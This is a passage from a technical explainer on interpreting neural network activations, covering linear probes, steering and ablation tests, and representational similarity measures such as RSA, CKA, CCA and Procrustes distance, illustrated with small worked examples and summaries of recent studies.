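The discriminant gives unit 2 a weight almost as large as unit 1's, although unit 2 on its own carries no information about the property. Anyone who assumed that large weights identify the units carrying the signal would wrongly include unit 2.

Neuroscientists encountered this problem before people began decoding language models. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) discuss which analyses can show where a brain function originates, which a surgeon needs to know before removing tissue. In a companion paper, *Parameter interpretation, regularization and source localization in multivariate linear models*, they call a decoder's weights an extraction filter. The filter isolates a signal, so its weights depend on the noise as well as the signal. An activation pattern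 instead describes how the measurements change when the signal changes.

*Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies their conversion from one to the other. For a single decoder it is

a = Cₓw / σ²

where Cₓ is the covariance of the activations over all inputs, with both classes pooled, and σ² is the variance of the decoder's output. In the two-unit layer, the gap between the classes adds 0.25 to unit 1's variance, so Cₓ has 1.25 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. For the discriminant, Cₓw = (1.25 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.44, 0). The output variance is also 0.44, so the pattern is (1, 0). Unit 2 has dropped out, and what remains is the difference of means. With two classes, the discriminant's pattern always points along the difference of means.

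*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives a more extreme example, in which one feature equals the target minus some noise and a second feature is that noise. The best decoder adds the two features with equal weights, but the conversion brings the second feature's value to about zero.

The conversion shows which units vary with the decoder's output. These match the units that vary with the property only to the extent that the decoder has isolated the property. For example, the difference-of-means decoder's output is unit 1, and the conversion gives (1.25, 0.9)/1.25 = (1, 0.72). Unit 2 reappears because the decoder's output still contains the shared noise.

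### Truth decoders on unfamiliar text

A decoder's ranking can also change with the data in real models. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained decoders to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical questions. They paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with one correct and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles. They trained the decoders on the textbook-style versions of 400 questions, using one layer per model. The scores below are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

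| Model | Textbook: logistic | Textbook: mean difference | Clinical notes: logistic | Clinical notes: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.737 | 0.747 | 0.659 | 0.692 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.770 | 0.731 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 0.749 | 0.712 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.801 | 0.789 | 0.732 | 0.778 |

On textbook prose, logistic regression did better in three of the four models. On clinical notes, which use fragments and abbreviations, the difference of means did better in all four. The clinical-note columns include some questions whose textbook versions were in the training set. On held-out questions alone, the difference of means had a slightly larger average advantage, at 0.070.

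Mishra and colleagues suspect that the penalty made the logistic decoder fit textbook prose too closely. This is doubtful, because a stronger penalty moves logistic regression towards the difference of means. The logistic decoder seems more likely to have relied on correlations between units that hold in textbook prose and weaken in clinical notes, as in the last column of the two-unit table, though the scores aren't enough to confirm this.

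A decoder with one hidden layer of 128 units scored 0.037 higher than logistic regression on average. The confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that the signal is mostly linear. This is a reasonable approximation, but with 100 held-out questions the intervals are wide (0.74 to 0.86 for Llama on textbook prose), so the signal could also have a small nonlinear part.

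Decoders trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.488 over all layers. Picking the best layer for each test, as in the main results, raised that average to between 0.54 and 0.58, depending on the style. The fair baseline for a best-layer score is therefore somewhat above 0.5.

The logistic decoder's score fell by 0.095 on average when the writing style changed and by 0.031 on medical specialties missing from its training data. It fell by 0.12 on medical questions from the MMLU benchmark and by 0.21, to 0.561, on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions. Rewriting MedMCQA's questions in MedQA's format while keeping the original answers barely changed the score (0.559), but when Claude rewrote the answers as well, it rose to 0.727. The decoder may therefore be partly detecting how Claude phrases right and wrong answers. A test on 84 real patients' questions can't rule this out, because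 Claude also wrote the answers there.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained and tested new decoders on altered statements rather than applying a trained decoder to new data, so a drop in accuracy could not come from a failure to transfer. They used ten models and four sets of statements, which they altered with typos, negation, unusual word order, or translation into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar a text was by its perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability.

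For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on simple factual statements, a linear decoder, a nonlinear decoder and a method based on the model's own true/false answers all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. AUROC fell at almost the same rate for the linear and nonlinear decoders (slopes of −0.43 and −0.46), so the nonlinear decoder's extra capacity did not slow the decline. It fell faster for the method based on the model's answers (−0.64).

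Haller and colleagues conclude that truth representations depend on superficial resemblance to training text. Decoder performance also declined when they kept only questions the model had answered correctly, so missing knowledge does not fully explain the decline. It may still partly reflect the model's failure to understand some of the garbled statements, rather than how it stores facts. Mishra and colleagues found only a modest loss in performance on clinical notes and colloquial text, even though this text had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions. Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to predict how much a decoder's performance declines.

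### Grammaticality with two different decoders

Two papers from 2026 looked for a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Each tested its own direction on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself".

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) used the difference of means as the decoder in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They fitted it to 1,600 example sentences from the linguistics literature, using each model's last layer, and tested it on BLiMP's 67 datasets. They counted a dataset as a success if the decoder beat one trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least 5%. The success rate ranged from 13.4% in the smallest model to 94.0% in Qwen3-14B.

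Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained penalised logistic regression decoders on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For training data, they took up to 50,000 ordinary sentences and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They chose the best layer for each model, usually one near the middle.

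The papers differ on whether activations indicate grammaticality better than the probability a model assigns to a sentence. Wang and colleagues' decoder identified the grammatical sentence in roughly 80% to 88% of BLiMP pairs, depending on the model, compared with 75% to 80% for probability. In Li and Kim's experiments, probability generally did better. Their decoder ranged from 13.4 percentage points below probability to 6.9 above, and it did better only in some of the larger models.

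This reversal can't be credited to the decoder alone, because the training sentences and the layers also differed. Li and Kim mention both the simple decoder and the untuned layer as reasons for their lower accuracy. The advantage also varies within Wang and colleagues' results. For agreement between a pronoun and its antecedent, as in the cats example, probability was right in 98% or 99% of pairs and the decoder in 90% to 98%.

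The papers agree that grammaticality is not merely probability in another form. Li and Kim trained decoders on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which should severely reduce the performance of a decoder that relies on probability, but the largest average loss in any model was 3.19 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found correlations of only 0.09 to 0.47 between decoder scores and string probabilities.

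Both decoders also transferred to other languages, but unevenly. Wang and colleagues' English-trained decoder for Gemma-2-9B reached 0.83 on Swedish and 0.65 on Russian, while string probability reached 0.66 and 0.47. Li and Kim's success rates barely fell across languages in Llama models but dropped sharply in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

The 42 degrees in the two-unit example is small for a large model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared all three rules on 41 conflicts between a developer's instruction in the system prompt and a user's instruction. For example, one instruction might ask for JSON (a structured data format) and the other for plain prose. A program checked which instruction the model had followed. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt only 10% of the time.

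The decoders predicted which side would win from the activations at the last token of the prompt. On data with equal numbers of each outcome, their best accuracies were 0.81 for the difference of means (layer 14), 0.92 for logistic regression (layer 20) and 0.97 for the discriminant (layer 26). A classifier without access to activations reached 0.80 using only the type of conflict, the wording styles and which of the two instructions was in the system prompt. The difference of means was barely more accurate than this baseline, although it was well above the roughly 0.50 obtained with shuffled labels.

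Even the discriminant's 17-point margin calls for some caution, because the baseline adds up a separate weight for each feature and can't fully capture the effects of combinations. For example, a model might produce JSON rather than prose wherever the JSON instruction appears. It would then follow the system prompt in one arrangement and the user in the other, but the baseline has only one weight for the arrangement, which all 41 conflicts share. A layer might encode such combinations of prompt features without encoding any decision between the system prompt and the user, so a baseline that included them would be a harder test.

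The directions themselves had little in common. Averaged across layers, the absolute cosine was 0.022 (about 89 degrees) between the difference of means and the discriminant, 0.069 (86 degrees) between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.296 (73 degrees) between logistic regression and the discriminant. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so 0.022 is not far above chance. The three pairs ranked in the same order in Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b. Reports of a direction for a property in such a model therefore need to specify the method used to find it.

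### Which direction the network uses

Decoding can't show which of these directions the network uses. Suppose two networks share the two-unit layer, but the next layer computes x₁ in the first network and x₁ − 0.9x₂ in the second. The shared layer's activations are identical in both, so every decoder gives the same results for both. Telling the networks apart requires changing the activations. Adding 1 to unit 2 doesn't affect the first network's output but lowers the second's by 0.9.

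Removal tests, or amnesic probing, delete a direction and measure the effect on the network's output. For a direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces each activation vector h with h − (v·h)v and trains a new decoder to see whether the property can still be decoded. If it can, the researcher removes the new decoder's direction too, and repeats this until decoding accuracy falls to chance. The researcher then runs the rest of the network on the altered activations. If the network gets worse at some task, and removing the same number of random directions hurts performance less, the task probably relied on something the test removed.

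The direction that decodes a property most accurately isn't necessarily the best one to remove to erase that property. In the two-unit layer, deleting the difference of means leaves only unit 2, and no decoder does better than chance. Deleting the discriminant instead leaves a combination of both units, from which a new decoder is still right about 60% of the time.

A direction can also be removed from the decoder instead of from the network's activations. Li and Kim did this to check whether their decoder was responding to general oddness, such as implausible events, instead of grammar. They subtracted the part of its weights that pointed along a decoder for those other properties, and its performance hardly changed. This is good evidence about what the decoder responds to, but it doesn't show what the network uses, because the activations didn't change.

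Steering adds a direction, so that h becomes h + αv. If later layers depend on the activations through some weighted sum r·h, steering changes that sum by α(r·v), regardless of how well v classifies inputs. The discriminant is also at a disadvantage for steering because it favours directions along which activations vary little. In the two-unit layer, the standard deviation within a class is 0.32 along the discriminant and 1 along the difference of means. A steering step of the same size therefore moves the activations about three times as many standard deviations along the discriminant as along the difference of means.

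Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of their conflicts at layer 12. They excluded broken text, which would otherwise have distorted the results. One setting appeared to raise obedience to the system prompt to 27.6%, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. Without steering, the model obeyed the system prompt in 13.2% of usable answers. The discriminant separated the two outcomes best at this layer, but steering along it raised obedience only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition.

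The most effective direction was an average of four logistic decoders, one trained on each conflict, which raised obedience to 53.0%. At a somewhat lower strength, the averaged direction gave 39.5% obedience, while each of the four directions alone gave between 11% and 26%. Obedience exceeded 65% in six of the eight combinations of conflict and instruction order but stayed near zero in the other two. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the plain difference of means, so it is unknown whether the least accurate decoder would have steered more effectively than the most accurate one.

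A successful steering experiment shows that a push along v changes the behaviour at that layer and strength and on those prompts, but not that the network normally uses v to produce that behaviour. Any direction v with a positive r·v will have some effect, and a large push may produce the same behaviour through a mechanism the network seldom uses. When steering fails, the direction may be irrelevant, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength.

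Removing a direction can also give ambiguous results. If performance drops, the cause may be the loss of another property that shared the direction. If performance doesn't change, the network may not use the property, may hold a nonlinear copy that linear removal misses, or may rebuild the property from other tokens in later layers.

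## Similarity measures and the differences each one ignores

Unlike a decoder, a similarity measure does not require the researcher to name a property in advance. Klabunde and colleagues catalogue more than thirty such measures, and Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most of them into two families. Measures in the first family learn a mapping between the units of the two networks, while those in the second make a table of similarities between inputs for each network and then compare the tables.

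Three small networks make the differences easy to compute. Let a be 1 if property A holds for an input and −1 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for property B. Over the four inputs, a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1).

| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5a | b |
| Y | a | b |
| Z | a | none |

X is the layer from the four-input example, and Y is the same layer with its first unit divided by 5. Z contains no information about b. The measure determines whether X is more similar to Y or Z.

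### Representational similarity analysis

RSA has four steps:

1. Choose the conditions, which are the inputs (or groups of inputs) that both systems receive.
2. Choose a distance d and compute it between the activation vectors of every pair of conditions.
3. Collect the results in a dissimilarity matrix, or RDM, with entries Dᵢⱼ = d(xᵢ, xⱼ). It is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so M conditions give M(M − 1)/2 separate distances.
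4. Correlate these distances with the corresponding distances from the other system.

The rows and columns of an RDM represent conditions, not units, so two systems can be compared even if they have different numbers of units or were measured in different ways. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* compared two types of brain recording with the layers of an image network using 24 object conditions, which give 276 distances per RDM. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the matrix as capturing which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it de-emphasises.

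RSA leaves both the distance and the correlation open. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the original version used Pearson's correlation between activation vectors in step 2 and Spearman's correlation in step 4. (Spearman's is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks.) With squared Euclidean distances, the three networks have these RDM entries:

| The pair differs in | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
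| b only | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| a only | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| both | 104 | 8 | 4 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.53 for X and Y and 0.999 for X and Z. Spearman's is 0.87 for both pairs, because ranks don't show that 100 and 104 are close together and far from 4. Changing only the statistic in step 4 therefore removes Z's clear advantage over Y as a match for X.

The choice of distance can matter even more. Correlation distance, which is one minus Pearson's correlation, subtracts each activation vector's mean across units. In X, two inputs are at distance 0 if they share a and at distance 2 otherwise, so b is missing from the RDM. Rotating X by 45 degrees leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged, but the correlation distance is now 0 for inputs that share b and 2 for all others, so a is missing instead. Correlation distance also depends on the axes in wider layers, but two units exaggerate the effect because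 the correlation between two pairs of numbers can only be 1 or −1.

### Linear CKA

For the remaining formulas, let X and Y be any two activation matrices with each column's mean already subtracted. The table XXᵀ then holds the inner product of every pair of inputs. Linear CKA treats the two tables as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

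Here ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The second form gives the same number from products between units, which are easier to compute by hand. In the example, a·a and b·b are both 4 and a·b is 0, so:

- CKA(X, Y) = (20² + 4²) / (√(100² + 4²) · √(4² + 4²)) = 416 / 566.1 ≈ 0.735
- CKA(X, Z) = 20² / (√(100² + 4²) · 4) = 400 / 400.3 ≈ 0.999

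Property b contributes only 16 of the 416 in the first numerator, so its complete absence from Z barely lowers the similarity score, whereas the change in the scale of a lowers it a lot.

### Canonical correlation and Procrustes distance

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v

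It then finds the most correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. Researchers usually report the mean of the correlations ρᵢ or the mean of their squares.

For X and Y, both canonical correlations are 1, because weights can undo the factor of 5. X and Z have only one canonical correlation, between a and a, and it is also 1. Kornblith and colleagues divide the sum of the squared correlations by the width of the narrower layer, which gives 1 in both cases and doesn't reveal that Z lacks b. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) uses the sum without dividing, which gives 2 for X and Y and 1 for X and Z. A paper that reports "CCA similarity" therefore needs to specify which summary it uses.

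Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation or reflection Q:

P(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗)

The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions). If one layer is narrower, the researcher adds columns of zeros to it. In the example, no rotation improves the fit. X and Y differ by 4a, a distance of 8, while X and Z differ by 4a and b, a distance of √68 ≈ 8.25. So X is slightly closer to Y than to Z.

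Most of both distances comes from X being larger overall. To remove this, a researcher can divide by the two sizes, which gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

s(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

This is 24/28.8 ≈ 0.83 for X and Y and 20/20.4 ≈ 0.98 for X and Z. Normalising has reversed the order.

### Linear predictivity and nearest neighbours

Linear predictivity is the share of one layer's variance that a linear regression can predict from the other layer:

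R²(X from Y) = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖², over all matrices B

The score depends on the direction of prediction. X predicts both Y and Z perfectly, and Y predicts X perfectly. But Z predicts only 100/104 ≈ 0.96 of the variance in X and half of the variance in Y. As with decoders, the score should be computed on held-out inputs.

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the closest inputs. Let Nₓ(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in network X. The score averages the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of inputs that appear in either set:

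J(X, Y) = (1/N) Σᵢ |Nₓ(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / |Nₓ(i) ∪ N_Y(i)|

With k = 1, every input's nearest neighbour in both X and Z is the one that shares a, so their overlap is 1. In Y, the input that shares a and the input that shares b are equally near, and breaking the ties at random gives an average overlap of 0.5 with X. With k = 2, X and Y have the same neighbours, so their overlap is 1, while Z has ties for the second neighbour and an average overlap of 0.67 with X. Changing only k therefore changes whether Y or Z is closer to X.

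### Invariances

A measure is invariant to a change if its value stays the same after the change. The table lists the invariances that Klabunde et al. and Kornblith et al. give for each measure, and the results for the example. The row for matched units uses the Procrustes similarity with Q restricted to reordering the units.

| Measure | Reordering units | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | X and Y | X and Z |
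|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (squared distance, Pearson) | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.53 | 0.999 |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.735 | 0.999 |
| Mean canonical correlation | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (lower is closer) | yes | yes | no | no | 8 | 8.25 |
| Procrustes similarity | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Linear predictivity of X | yes | yes | yes | predictor only | 1 | 0.96 |
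| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 | 0.67 |
| Matched units | yes | no | yes | no | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Kornblith and colleagues point out that any measure ignoring both rotations and the scale of each unit must also ignore every other invertible linear map. This is because any invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a separate stretch along each axis, followed by another rotation.

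### Choosing a measure for a question

Linear predictivity in both directions is a good way to test whether linear decoders could recover the same properties from two layers. X and Y predict each other perfectly, so anything a linear decoder can read from one it can also read from the other. Z scores 0.96, but the missing 4% is an entire property, b. Such a high score would badly mislead a researcher who cared about b.

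A researcher may instead want to know whether two layers arrange the inputs in the same way, perhaps because a later analysis uses distances. RSA, CKA and the Procrustes similarity suit this question, and they correctly rate X and Z as similar. K-means with two clusters splits both X and Z by a, but in Y the split by b is equally good. However, a CKA of 0.999 between a network before and after further training doesn't prove that the network has kept every property it had, because X would still score that high after losing b.

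A measure that ignores rotation is unsuitable for questions about individual units. Rotating Y by 45 degrees gives a network whose two units are (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, so each unit now mixes both properties. CKA and the Procrustes similarity between Y and the rotated network are both 1, while the best one-to-one matching of units gives 0.71.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced a similar difference through training. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with an extra objective that made units specialise in single digits. The specialised networks scored 0.961 on RSA and 0.976 on CKA when compared with ordinary networks, about the same as ordinary networks scored when compared with each other (0.958 and 0.976). But a measure of how the units' response patterns relate to one another fell from 0.958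 to 0.502. The specialised networks were also somewhat worse at recognising heavily blurred digits (28.2% against 31.8%). High RSA and CKA scores are expected here, because a rotation can turn specialised units into mixed ones without changing the distance between any two inputs. The difference matters for tracing a computation through particular units, though it may not matter for decoding the digit.

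### The case against ignoring every invertible map

Canonical correlation ignores every invertible linear map. As with the factor of 5, the argument for ignoring these maps is that the next layer's weights can undo them. Kornblith and colleagues accept that this argument is intuitive but reject its conclusion.

Their first objection is that a measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations can fail to distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs. If no input's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others in either layer, some invertible matrix turns one layer's activations into the other's, so the measure must give both layers the same score against any third layer. Centring the activations lowers the required number of units by one, so three units are enough for four inputs. A layer with units a, b and a × b would then have canonical correlations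 of 1 with three units of random numbers, provided the random columns were linearly independent. Collecting more inputs helps, but Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional networks have more units in a layer than there are images in the training set.

Their other objection, that scale carries information, holds for any number of inputs. Gradient descent, the standard training method, progresses fastest along the directions in which activations vary most. If training stops early, or the network has more parameters than it needs, the solution depends on the scale of those directions. Distances between inputs also depend on scale, and they are useful for tasks such as transferring the style of one image to another. A measure that ignores scale would give the same score to two networks that match only in their directions of greatest variation as to two that match only in their directions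 of least variation. In Kornblith and colleagues' own tests, CKA was much better than canonical correlation at matching corresponding layers of separately trained convolutional networks.

These are good reasons to keep scale when studying learning or the arrangement of inputs. They are weaker when studying what a trained network computes, because its later weights can amplify a small direction as much as the task requires. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can tend to zero for pairs of networks that compute the same function. In an adapted version of the example, one layer is (Ka, b) and the other is (a, Kb). Each is an invertible map of the other, so their canonical correlations are 1, but their CKA is 2K²/(K⁴ + 1), which is 0.08 for K = 5 and 0.02 for K = 10.

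*Contravariance Theory* also lists duplicated units as a factor that affects CKA. A network with 25 copies of the unit a and one unit b has the same table of inner products as X, so its CKA with X is 1 and its CKA with Y is 0.735. All of its units have the same scale, so standardising them wouldn't remove the effect. A property can therefore dominate CKA either because one unit carries it strongly or because many units carry it weakly. Whether such redundancy should count as importance again depends on the purpose of the comparison.

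### Similarity scores and true distances

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, make a separate demand. They want measures that are metrics in the mathematical sense, which requires three things:

- The distance is zero only between representations that the researcher has decided to treat as equivalent.
- The distance from X to Y equals the distance from Y to X.
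- The distance from Y to Z is never greater than the distance from Y to X plus the distance from X to Z (the triangle inequality).

Linear predictivity fails the second condition, symmetry. Measures based on RSA, CKA and canonical correlation are symmetric but can fail the third, the triangle inequality. In the example, if we use 1 − CKA as a distance, X and Z are 0.001 apart and X and Y are 0.265 apart, so Y and Z should be at most 0.266 apart, but they are 0.293 apart.

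A clustering algorithm may rely on the assumption that two networks close to a third are also close to each other, and the guarantees for some algorithms depend on it. Whether a similarity measure satisfies this assumption hardly matters for comparing two or three networks, but Williams and colleagues had much larger collections in mind, including a database of 432,000 networks.

There is often a simple fix. Taking the arccosine of the Procrustes similarity or of the mean canonical correlation gives an angle that satisfies the triangle inequality. The same works for CKA, since it is already a cosine. The three angles are 2.3 degrees between X and Z, 42.7 between X and Y, and 45 between Y and Z, so the first two add up exactly to the third.

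Williams and colleagues also give a general method, which is to preprocess each representation and then find the smallest distance or angle between them over a set of allowed transformations. The transformations must preserve distances, and the set must include the inverse of each one, so that aligning X to Y is equivalent to aligning Y to X. Allowing only reorderings of units gives a strict unit-by-unit comparison. Allowing rotations of centred activations gives the Procrustes distance. Whitening the activations first, which removes correlations between units and gives every direction the same variance, leads to canonical correlation. A parameter between 0 and 1 controls the amount of whitening, so researchers can choose a measure between these last two.

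The case for using metrics is convincing when clustering or mapping large collections of networks, but it doesn't help with deciding how much b should count. The arccosine preserves the order of the scores, so X is still much closer to Z than to Y.

### RSA, CKA and canonical correlation as relatives

Neuroscientists mostly use RSA and machine-learning researchers mostly use CKA, and the two usually give different numbers. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that one step accounts for the difference between their common forms. Squared Euclidean distances and inner products are related by

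Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

where K = XXᵀ. The first term is the same all along row i and the second all along column j. Centring the table, which means adjusting it so that every row and column adds up to zero, therefore removes both terms and leaves −2 times the centred K. The factor of −2 appears in both networks' tables and cancels in the cosine. RSA with squared Euclidean distances, a centring step and a cosine comparison is therefore exactly linear CKA.

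In the example, the first row of X's RDM is (0, 4, 100, 104), which centring changes to (−52, −48, 48, 52). The first row of Y's RDM is (0, 4, 4, 8), which becomes (−4, 0, 0, 4). The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order. The cosine of the two centred tables is 416/566.1 ≈ 0.735, the same as CKA. Without centring, the cosine is 0.88. Pearson's correlation gives 0.53 because it subtracts a single overall mean and leaves out the diagonal.

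Centring also affects the lowest possible score. Williams gives an example with three conditions in two dimensions where CKA is zero but the uncentred cosine is about 1/3, the lowest value possible for three points in two dimensions. A cosine of 1/3 therefore doesn't indicate modest similarity in this case. Williams leaves open whether researchers should always centre RDMs, and his proof doesn't cover versions that use Spearman's correlation.

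*Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) is an earlier version of this work. Kornblith and colleagues had already derived the link between CKA and canonical correlation. Whitening both layers and then computing linear CKA gives the mean squared canonical correlation, apart from a factor that depends on the widths of the two layers. The Procrustes similarity also has a counterpart among the table-based measures. Klabunde and colleagues note that it matches the normalised Bures similarity, which is computed from the inner products between inputs, so the boundary between Harvey, Larsen and Williams's two families is not sharp.

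The measures differ mostly in how they weight directions. In the example, the directions a and b line up across the networks, so the weights are easy to see. Let λ be the sum of squared activations along a direction. In X, λ is 100 for a and 4 for b, and in Y it is 4 for both.

| Measure | Weight of a direction | Share of b in the comparison of X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | equal | 2 of 4, or 50% |
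| Procrustes similarity | √(λ in X × λ in Y) | 4 of 24, or 17% |
| Linear CKA | λ in X × λ in Y | 16 of 416, or 4% |

### Similarity as agreement between decoders

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect these measures to decoding. Take a target z, which assigns a number to each of the N inputs, and find the weights w that maximise

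(1/N) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term rewards a readout Xw that matches the target z. The second term is a penalty defined by G = αC + βI, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations and I is the identity matrix. The α part penalises large readouts and the β part penalises large weights. The best weights are w* = (1/N) G⁻¹Xᵀz. The same procedure applied to the second network's activations Y gives v*, and the inner product of the two readouts, ⟨Xw*, Yv*⟩, measures their agreement.

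Harvey and colleagues then average this agreement over random targets with equal variance for every input and no correlation between inputs. After normalisation, a penalty on weights alone (α = 0) gives linear CKA. A penalty on the size of the readout alone (β = 0) gives the mean squared canonical correlation for layers of equal width. Using both penalties leads to a distance called GULP.

In the example, set β = 1 and α = 0. For the target a, the best weight on X's first unit is 5, so the readout is 25a. For the target b, the readout is only b. From Y the readouts are a and b, and from Z they are a and nothing. Then

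CKA(X, Y) = (25 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√(25² + 1²) · √(1² + 1²)) ≈ 0.735

which matches the earlier result. If the penalty falls on the readout instead, X gives a and b at equal size, and the agreement with Y rises to 1.

Decoders can differ in accuracy on two layers even when the layers' CKA is high. The decoders in this theorem produce a larger readout for a than for b, and CKA counts that difference in size. An ordinary decoder with a threshold recovers b perfectly from X and not at all from Z, although the CKA is 0.999.

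The random targets are a further limitation. If targets are uncorrelated across inputs, two nearly identical photographs are as likely to get opposite labels as two unrelated ones, which is seldom true of tasks people care about. Harvey and colleagues discuss relaxing this assumption and point out that a researcher could fix the target instead of averaging over random ones.

The Procrustes distance does not equal an average of this kind, but Harvey and colleagues prove that each limits the other. Let d be the average decoding distance, meaning the root of the mean squared difference between the two readouts. Let R be the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions over which the two networks' tables differ. After suitable normalisation, the Procrustes distance P satisfies

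P² ≤ √R · d

and P can range from 0 to about 1.41. If d is 0.1, P is at most 0.38 when R is 2, but the limit rises to 0.84 when R is 50. In the other direction, a small P always forces d to be small. Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter of the two. *Contravariance Theory* reports that high linear CKA implies high scaled-Procrustes similarity, and Harvey and colleagues' inequality suggests that such a guarantee gets weaker as the differences spread over more directions.

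Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2025), in *Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear Decoding*, replaced random targets with the responses of one person's V4, a visual area of the brain. They compared 56 trained and untrained image networks with human V4 recordings, using 1,000 photographs. The trained networks clustered in much the same way as they did under CKA. This is some evidence that CKA, which averages over random targets, can be a reasonable default when nobody knows which targets matter.

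They also searched for the single target on which the image network AlexNet and one person's V4 differed most. This target ordered the photographs partly by colour or by what they showed, so it gave a rough idea of where the two systems differed, which a single score can't do. A researcher who already knows which property matters can use that property as the target. With b as the target, X and Y produce the same readout, while the agreement between X and Z is zero.

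## Tests of similarity measures against known differences between networks

The small network X is closer to Y under linear predictivity but closer to Z under CKA. The formulas explain this disagreement, but not which measure a researcher should believe when comparing trained networks. Researchers can investigate that by testing the measures where the answer is already known, for example after deliberately removing information from a layer.

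### Deleted components and random seeds

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judge similarity measures by two criteria used for diagnostic tests. A measure's value should change when a network's function changes (sensitivity) and stay much the same when the function does (specificity). They compare linear CKA, Procrustes distance on activations scaled to the same overall size, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which averages the canonical correlations, giving more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activations.

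One test of specificity used pairs of 12-layer BERT models that differed only in their random seed and should therefore be much alike. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own model. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer together than layers 4 and 7 or layers 7 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only if they were at least four or five apart.

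To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components (directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them) from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which they vary least. Before any deletion, a linear decoder classified the sentiment of film reviews with 80% accuracy. They called a deletion detectable once the altered layer was further from the original than the last layers of two models with different seeds were from each other.

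| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Decoder accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the decoder had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA detected the change. This fits the way CKA weights directions, since those with low variance barely affect the score.

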